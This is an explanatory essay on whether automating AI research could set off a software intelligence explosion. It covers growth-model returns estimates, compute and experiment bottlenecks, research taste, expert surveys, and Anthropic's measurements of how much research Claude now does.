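Economists have a standard formula for how research improves technology. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, applies it to software in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful research a given amount of compute can do, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

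dA/dt = k R^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is how fast efficiency rises, k is a constant, and ^ means "to the power of". The two Greek letters stand for the two opposing effects.

λ (lambda) describes how well research effort adds up when many people or AIs work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

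β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is k R^λ A^(−β). With β equal to 1, the same researchers manage half the percentage growth once the software is twice as good.

While people do the research, the research effort R depends on how many researchers the companies hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to the software's efficiency A, because doubling the efficiency doubles the research effort. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). As the software improves, the growth rate therefore rises if the returns parameter, r = λ/β, is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

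The same r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate r now, before AI does the research. For instance, if research input has been growing by 10% a year for a long time and efficiency by 14%, r is about 1.4.

If β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. For r = 1.2, this factor is 0.87, so the second doubling takes 5.2 months and the third takes 4.5. For r = 0.8, the factor is 1.15, so they take 6.9 and 7.9 months.

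| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to 32 times the efficiency | Time to about 1,000 times | Time to about a million times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 3 years 4 months | 10 years | 50 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2 years 6 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 1 year 11 months | 2 years 11 months | 3 years 7 months |

A modest difference in r makes a modest difference at first and an enormous one later.

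With r = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that the formula fits infinitely many of them into about 46 months. In practice, r must fall below 1 well before the 51st doubling. After 50 doublings, the software would be about a quadrillion times as efficient as at the start, and the next doubling would take about four hours. Researchers could not train a model or finish a serious experiment in that time. Software efficiency also has a limit, since no program could make a pocket calculator do an expert's work.

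Human population growth also accelerated for a long time. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that the population took roughly 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 to 6.4 billion. Extending that curve would have given an infinite population, but growth slowed.

The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it does so also depends on the sizes of λ and β. Eth and Davidson's simplest calculations set λ to 1, so that ten AIs do in one month what one does in ten. With r = 3, each doubling then takes 63% as long as the last. A later Forethought model uses the equivalent of λ = 0.3, because it allows for crowding and for research's need for experiments. In that model, r = 1.2 makes each doubling take about 97% as long as the last, so the pace of progress doubles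 after about 20 doublings, compared with five in the example above.

### Published estimates of r

The best data come from chess. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), which Epoch AI summarises, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software, including Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers improve in public. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each update adds to its playing strength, and the researchers converted this into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research input by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. Their estimate of r was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is only a little more than one standard error below the threshold.

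For each of the other fields, the researchers had only one output figure, an average rate of improvement over several years, which they compared with growth in the number of people publishing on the subject. Their central estimates were 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. All four exceed 1, but none by a statistically significant margin. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4.

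Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result because the data are better, but chess is less relevant because the Stockfish data don't concern the training of large neural networks. The image recognition figure does concern neural networks, but it measures the compute needed to train them, and the formula requires the compute needed to run them. The reinforcement learning figure measures how much data a system needs. So nobody has directly estimated r for the kind of software that would be in the feedback loop. Epoch AI concludes that the evidence for a software-only explosion is not strong, though it considers one possible. Economists have estimated r for the whole US economy at only about 0.3, so software research does look unusually productive.

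Eth and Davidson started from the same estimates and adjusted them. They thought counting improvements made after pretraining might double r, and counting gains in ability as well as efficiency might double it again, which gave a range of about 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past software progress happened while researchers were getting more and more chips for their experiments. They were reluctant to give a probability at all, but put the chance of a software explosion on fixed hardware at 30% to 60% if people did nothing to slow it down.

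Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, built up a single central estimate, starting from the 1.4 for image recognition:

- They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models.
- They raised it to 4 for improvements made after pretraining.
- They cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer be growing.
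- They cut it again to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger clusters of chips on which to discover new methods.
- They took off a further 0.5 because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits.

The result is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Each adjustment has a reason, but most of the sizes are judgement calls. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. If the later adjustments keep their proportions, 1.7 gives a final r of about 1.0 and 2.5 gives about 1.5, so the choice between these two kinds of evidence can determine whether progress is estimated to accelerate.

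Their probability of acceleration, about 60%, follows almost directly from their range of 0.4 to 3.6. They treat every equal percentage step in that range as equally likely, and on that scale 58% of the range lies above 1, the threshold for acceleration. The probability fairly summarizes their uncertainty but adds no evidence beyond the range.

| What the estimate covers | r | Source |
|---|---|---|
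| US economy | About 0.3 | Epoch AI |
| Stockfish chess program | 0.83 | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Eth and Davidson |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Eth and Davidson |
| Logic puzzle solvers | 3.5 | Eth and Davidson |
| AI software on fixed chips | 0.5 to 2 | Eth and Davidson |
| AI software once AI does the research | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | Davidson and Houlden |

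Others have estimated r from the AI companies' growth. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, estimated that algorithms were improving three- to fourfold a year while the companies' effective research labour grew 1.6-fold and their hardware fourfold. If labour was responsible for nearly all of the improvement, r would be between 2 and 3. If hardware was responsible instead, the returns to labour would be weak and a software explosion unlikely. The growth figures don't show how much each contributed, because labour and hardware rose together.

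*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gets a less favourable answer from a similar calculation. Its figures for research input and software progress give an r of about 1 when compute and labour grow together. But if compute accounts for two thirds of the research input and stops growing, the effective r falls to roughly a third of that. The post proposes testing this by experiment, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they achieve.

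The highest of these estimates is about ten times the lowest, and they fall on both sides of the critical threshold. More historical data will not narrow the range much, because they come from people doing research with a growing supply of chips. Data from research done by AI might. In the discussion of *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, from January 2026, one contributor expected early automated research to resemble a large amount of human labour. The returns companies see in the first stages would therefore be informative about the start of an explosion, but less so about its later stages, when AI might work quite differently.

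### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden also estimated the size of the jump. They imagined AI that replaces every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much research labour but the same number of chips.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that research would go 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32, rather than 900 times. Five AI researchers who answered a survey about this scenario gave overall speed-ups of between 2 and 20 times, which corresponds to about 10 times for software alone. Their answers about each separate source of speed-up implied 28 times, and the growth formula gives 15. Davidson and Houlden settled on 8 partly because weaker AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

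The size of the jump depends on how much more efficient AI software can become. By one estimate, the brain performs about 10^24 operations during thirty years of learning. If training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28, training could become some 10,000 times more efficient before it matched a person. It could then improve further, because people spend much of their lives on things unrelated to their profession, and a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on slow signals. Davidson and Houlden think there is room for between 6 and 16 tenfold improvements in all, the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. They say that this estimate involves a good deal of guesswork, and much of the improvement would have no precedent. The largest gain in the historical data they cite is a hundredfold over three years.

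Running the model many times with different values gave about a 60% chance of more than three years' AI progress within a single year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress in that time. The chance of three years' progress within four months was about 40%. Three years separated GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, from the first ChatGPT. The projected progress would start from AI that could already do the work of an AI company's research staff.

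With every parameter set to its central value, an initial speed-up of 8 makes software's first doubling take about 11 days, compared with about three months recently by the paper's measure. After eight doublings r has fallen below 1, and progress is only about a sixth faster than when the loop began. It slows from there, but software still doubles about 26 times in the first year, compared with four in an ordinary year. Most of the jump therefore comes from the huge workforce that arrives at the start, and very little from the feedback that the term "intelligence explosion" describes.

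AI that improves its own software can make large gains within a year even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in ten months. They consider this roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from software and hardware combined. In the first year, the initial speed-up may matter more than whether r exceeds 1, which is the subject of much of the debate.

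Davidson and Houlden's forecast assumes that nobody pauses to understand the new models, check that they are safe or take legal advice, so the predicted jump is too fast. It also assumes that the company gets no new chips, which makes the prediction too slow. The results hardly changed when they modelled AI taking over research gradually, or when they assumed that each new model needs retraining from scratch. The uncertainty about the inputs is much larger than the effect of either change, and they describe the whole exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

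Davidson and Houlden's forecast is moderate compared with others. Bostrom thought AI could plausibly go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, and Yudkowsky did not rule out seconds. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, describes a faster jump than Davidson and Houlden's central case, and they give about a 20% chance to an even faster one. By contrast, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would continue past a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

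### Adding the chip loops and the rest of the economy

If r for software is below 1, the chip loops could still make progress accelerate. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate r for chip technology at about 4, because chips have improved quickly relative to the research put into them. They reduce this estimate somewhat because experts think current chip designs are approaching physical limits. They argue that r for chip production is above 1 almost by construction, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in robot technology adds to that.

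They put the chance that each loop would accelerate by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. When loops work together, their r values add up. Neither a software loop at 0.6 nor a chip technology loop at 0.7 would keep accelerating alone, but their combined value of 1.3 would be enough. They think acceleration is about 90% likely with all three loops running, though they call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. The combined loop would have to wait for factories, so a 90% chance of eventual acceleration doesn't imply a jump within a year.

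In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) have since modelled a whole economy. In their model, research in one industry makes research in others more productive, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth accelerates if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, automating all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors made growth infinite within six years.

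Like Bostrom's 18 months, that endpoint should not be taken literally. The more useful finding is that the model needed little automation outside software to reach it. An r slightly below 1 for software, as the chess data suggest, would therefore be weak reassurance, because small contributions from other industries could make up the difference. In the model, bottlenecks do not change the result as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

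## What could slow the loop: compute, experiments and judgement

### The steps that AI does not speed up

AI may greatly speed up some parts of research but not others. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts that don't speed up limit the gain for the whole. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of that work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, a fivefold speedup at most.

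After code review became its bottleneck, Anthropic automated part of it, and Claude now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws. In a test on old changes, this tool caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the tool is a useful second check, but the test doesn't show whether it could replace human review. Anthropic has the same problem outside engineering, where its staff now produce far more ideas and projects than it can pursue.

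Under Amdahl's law, extra work on one task cannot make up for too little work on another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relaxes this assumption. For instance, a thousand cheap tests might partly make up for a hasty choice of what to test. With the value Tadepalli uses for this effect, AI that can do 80% of research tasks could raise a company's research capacity up to 62-fold, but only with unlimited AI labour. With 100 times as much AI labour as human labour, the formula gives about a 32-fold increase.

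In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion requires AI to do a growing share of the tasks (capability) and to get more research out of each chip (efficiency). Both are needed because the tasks left to humans become a bottleneck if only efficiency improves, and the same chips are spread over more tasks if only capability improves. Tadepalli estimates a return for each, similar to r in the growth model, and both returns must exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the uncertainty ranges extend below 1, to 0.60 and 0.45. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%.

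On these figures, unautomated tasks are the weaker constraint. But Tadepalli measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and a short task can be hard to automate. For example, a senior researcher may need only five minutes to see that an experiment is pointless. Tadepalli also assumes that the human share of the work shrinks at a steady rate. Toner and colleagues describe an alternative, the "expanding pie", in which progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Research might then go very fast while people remained central to it.

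### Compute for experiments

Tadepalli's simulations leave out the compute that experiments need, which may be the more serious limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. A million new AI researchers would need chips to run on, and would also have to share the chips available for experiments.

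Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a fixed supply of compute, but when it is below 1, the fixed supply limits output however much labour is added.

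Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that ceiling, giving labour and compute equal weight and assuming unlimited AI labour on today's chips:

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
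| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Estimates for other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, with US manufacturing at 0.7. If AI research resembled manufacturing, no number of brilliant AI researchers could make it more than about six times as fast.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research itself. They used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that period, and they measured how much more compute per employee the companies used as a result. Their estimate was 2.58, which implies that labour could easily replace compute.

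They then considered the possibility that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are useful. Those models have grown so quickly that such experiments have become more expensive, even though each calculation has become cheaper. On this assumption, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

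Both results reflect the growing share of research money that the companies have been spending on compute. If raw compute matters most, they bought much more of it as it became cheap, which suggests that it can substitute for labour. But if progress depends on large experiments, the companies spent more on these even as they became expensive, which suggests that they could not do without them.

The disagreement matters because the growth model's condition for an explosion, r above 1, is enough only if the elasticity is also above 1. If the elasticity is lower, fixed compute eventually limits progress, unless improvements become easier to find as software advances. Whitfill and Wu think this exception is implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

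Their data cannot show which version is right. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption especially weakens the estimate near zero, because it keeps the number of possible near-frontier experiments constant for the whole decade. The higher estimate is also fragile, because it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute differently. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

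### Cheaper and smaller experiments

Forethought argues for counting experiments rather than compute, because researchers need experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips with models of the same ability. AI researchers could also design experiments better and stop the unpromising ones early. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of these savings, so estimates from manufacturing probably overstate the bottleneck.

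Sceptics can reply that better software also improves the best models, so the number of experiments a company can run at the level of those models stays the same. Forethought answers that this number has fallen sharply over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet software progress did not slow down. This is good evidence that researchers can learn a lot from experiments well below that level, but weaker evidence about a world with fixed compute, because total compute grew enormously in those ten years.

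Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that much of the dispute depends on whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many of the gains depend on scale. Companies training at the frontier have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while developers of small models have gained far less. An important new method may therefore look unremarkable in a small test, and a company would need a great deal of compute to discover its value. Anthropic had a related difficulty in 2026, when a method that Claude agents had devised for supervising AI did not transfer cleanly to the company's full-sized models.

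Training compute also limits how much a discovery can improve a model. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better methods improve a model only as long as its training compute keeps up with them. An automated laboratory could then find many excellent methods but have to wait for more chips before using them.

Forethought's best guess is that the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is between 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute does little to limit progress until AI supplies about 100,000 times as much research labour as people do, so the loop could run for a long time before compute stops it. Forethought tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software becomes at least 100,000 times more efficient within a year on fixed hardware. Its analysis rests partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour,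 which they have never had.

Companies already have to choose between using compute to run experiments and using it to run AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The share must have started below 1%, but the increase shows that OpenAI now considers it worthwhile to run coding models on chips it could have used for experiments.

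### Research taste

Research taste is skill at choosing which problems and experiments to pursue and which results to trust. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that AI could easily produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was telling the good ones from the bad.

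Research taste is hard to train because the value of a research direction may not be clear for years, whereas code either passes its tests or fails. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but that models tend to learn what is typical of their data. The student also pointed out that experts with decades of experience struggle to judge ideas. This makes good training examples scarce, but also means that AI doesn't need to be very good at the task to match people.

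Anthropic suspects that models will lack taste for a while and then acquire it, as they did the ability to explain why jokes are funny. Claude has improved at choosing the next step in a research session, though mostly on a test built from moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic concedes it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce the judgement needed to set research goals.

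AI could speed up research a great deal even without the judgement to choose good research directions. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. If the figure is 5%, people could keep making all of those decisions and research could still go up to 20 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. But this would be a large one-time jump unless the human share of the work continued to shrink.

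Good research taste also reduces the need for compute, because a researcher who picks the right experiment first uses far fewer chips than one who tries twenty. AI with good taste would therefore ease the compute shortage, but AI that only carried out ideas faster would make it worse.

### Harder ideas and scarcer data

Researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

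Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each new model must add to research for the loop to accelerate despite this. They rate models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues think is too high. That is a gain of 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would have made the staff about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

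The 15% threshold is uncertain because it assumes that software efficiency and research input both triple every year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold in their formula to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed that. Research input may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

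Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data could account for most of what researchers count as software progress. Some of these gains, such as those from filtering out poor text, can be made only once. But AI can also make data. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a leading AI company said he had used AI to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. AI companies also have plenty of data about their own research but less about other industries, so a shortage of data may slow AI's effects in those industries more than it slows AI research.

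### Waiting times, chips and electricity

Some research takes time however many people or AIs work on it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes. They would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. A company can often speed up an experiment by giving it more chips, but then it can run fewer experiments at once. It can also improve a model after pretraining without repeating that long first stage. Waiting times are therefore better evidence against an intelligence explosion that takes days than against one that takes a year or two.

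If experiments are the bottleneck, the loop can go only as fast as companies can get more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. Anthropic lists chip factories, power grids and the connections between chips as possible limits on that growth. Politics may also limit it, since at least 20 US data centre projects fell through in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. But better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues think this is obviously happening already.

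### What researchers expect

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop with experts from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues reported that the participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but disagreed widely about how likely it was. Most of those with strong views expected either rapid progress to superintelligence or slower progress that would level off while AI was still worse than people in some important areas.

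Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle the matter soon, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence. For example, models at the time were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while a believer could blame poor software tools and expect the problem to disappear. If a believer pointed to the growing share of research that AI does, a sceptic could answer that AI had taken over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and that the remaining tasks could still slow progress later.

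Field and colleagues found a similar division among the 25 researchers they interviewed in August and September 2025, out of 182 invited. Seven were from leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five were from other backgrounds. Eleven named compute as a possible limit and five named data. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

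Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, adds that 12 of the 21 who gave a clear answer expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. But 16 of the 25 expressed some scepticism that the improvements would be self-reinforcing, so at least three people must be in both groups.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Interviewees explained the difference by saying that AI companies attract believers and need to impress investors, that their staff have seen many predictions of failure turn out wrong, and that universities reward criticism. The study cannot show which group is better informed. Its sample was not random, ten of the participants came through personal contacts or recommendations, and the interviews predate the advances of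 2026.

Numerical forecasts also vary. In August 2025, a METR study found that experts gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 in effective compute, which combines hardware and software progress. Skilled general forecasters gave it 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark was forecasting a different event, so his estimate could be consistent with the others.

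### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In one, progress stalls because good judgement does not come from more compute and data, or because chips and electricity run short. In another, AI does most of the research while people still set its direction and judge the results, so gains compound but human attention limits the pace. The third is full recursive self-improvement, in which people mainly oversee and check the work, and the pace depends on compute and on how quickly AI finds more efficient methods.

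Anthropic thinks the evidence points to human-directed progress, at least for now. Full self-improvement depends mostly on judgement, because AI that cannot choose good research goals will need people to choose them. Whether it would then cause an intelligence explosion depends more on compute and diminishing returns. If large experiments are necessary, a laboratory with no human researchers could still advance only as fast as its supply of chips grew.

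Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve. But AI companies were adding chips as those abilities improved, so the curve reflects both better software and more compute. It gives little indication of how long progress would continue if the supply of compute stopped growing.

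## How much AI research the companies' own models now do

### What companies mean by recursive self-improvement

Anthropic used "recursive self-improvement" in two senses within a few months. In June 2026 the company defined it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and said "we are not there yet". In September its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that it was already starting to happen across the industry. Amodei meant AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which he said had made progress "drastically faster" since about the summer. This was a less demanding definition, and Claude had not become fully autonomous in between.

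OpenAI's main goal falls between these two meanings. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision, and treats "rapid RSI" as something separate, which the company may or may not pursue. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said in March that "every successive model is built by the one before it". He added that people were still involved, and that full automation might come by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027, according to the Associated Press.

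Saying that a company has "begun" recursive self-improvement means little by itself. More useful measures are how much code AI writes, how much more the company's researchers get done, how much faster its software improves and how much faster its models improve. These can differ widely, and a company can produce eight times as much code while its models improve less than twice as fast.

### From lines of code to research

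Anthropic's leaders have said that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, counting scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's figure for May 2026, more than 80%, covers only lines that went into the main codebase. That figure may be slightly low, because Anthropic cannot trace the origin of every line and other programs generated some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude.

Code output per contributor has also grown, from 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa estimates the effect on research by assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that coding matters as much as all their other work, such as reading, thinking and discussing results. Under a standard economic formula, research output is then proportional to the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much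 code means about 2.8 times as much research output.

If extra code were useless without more of the other work, the gain could be at most twofold, because even instant coding would free only half of a researcher's day. Kwa thinks the figures rule this out, since researchers would then have had no reason to write eight times as much code, but that inference assumes they write only useful code.

Part of the eightfold increase in Anthropic's code is probably due to models' tendency to write longer programs than people do. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although this estimate comes from only ten people and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If AI lengthens Anthropic's code by the same factor, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold after correcting for length, and the gain in output falls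 from 2.8-fold to 2.1-fold.

Engineers also take on jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge told Anthropic that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of research, because it would never have had an engineer work on them for that long.

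### What researchers say about their own speed

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on even without AI, which should exclude jobs like the 800 fixes. Anthropic finds a large gain plausible but expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's research on how badly developers judge AI's effect on their own productivity.

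In a 2025 trial, METR took lists of tasks from open-source developers and randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The result is weak evidence about today's tools, which are far better, and some of the developers had little practice with AI. Still, it is a good reason to distrust surveys about how much AI helps, since the developers were wrong even about whether it helped.

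METR (2026) had newer data on developers by February, but the experiment had become harder to run because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. A trial that leaves out the tasks on which AI helps most will tend to underestimate AI's value.

METR (2026) also criticised an Anthropic staff survey in a May review of one of the company's risk reports, concluding that the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that the report overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by the autumn Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelvefold from the company's internal models. The increase from fourfold to twelvefold is probably more informative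 than either number, provided that staff exaggerated by about the same amount each time.

### How Claude does on Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic also measures how often Claude finishes what its staff ask for. Another copy of Claude reads each coding session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did the job without needing correction. *RSI Is the New AGI* gives the results by difficulty:

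| Type of task | Success in September 2025 | Success in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Under 80% | About 90% |
| Routine | 65% | 90% |
| Substantial | Under 40% | Over 80% |
| Open-ended | Under 20% | 76% |

The rise on open-ended tasks is too large to be measurement noise. But employees chose which tasks to give Claude, and they may have become better at choosing and describing them. A Claude model acting as the judge might also miss the kinds of mistakes that Claude makes.

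Another test gives each new Claude model the same task. Anthropic supplies code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and is not a speed-up of real training. Engineers have already optimized the code that trains frontier models, so it has much less waste left to remove. The test still shows that Claude is now far better than people at a common kind of research chore, in which it can change something, run it, time it and try again.

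Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in the experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The strong model's performance under this supervision falls between what the weak model can do alone and what the strong model can do after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between those two levels in roughly a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

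The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. But they had far more working hours than two people have in a week, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. A clear score lets researchers try many ideas with little effort and keep whatever works. That may be why the winning method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, though a method that people found the same way might also have failed.

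Anthropic tested Claude's research judgement using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. Its staff showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5 made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

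Because the researcher had erred in all of these cases, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's choice had been good. The models won only about 20% of the time, so the judge evidently did not just prefer Claude's answers. The 64% also does not show that Claude makes better decisions than researchers in general. If the 20% also applies to Mythos Preview, it would beat researchers more than half the time only if more than about two thirds of their decisions were mistakes like those in the first test.

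### The share of research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic replaced this mixture of tests with the figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which cover how much research AI does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic intends to publish the figures regularly, according to Reuters, and has encouraged its rivals to do the same.

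The best-known figure is that Claude led 26% of research and development in August. "Leading" means only completing most of a task under supervision, so a person may still have chosen the task, checked the result and done some of the work.

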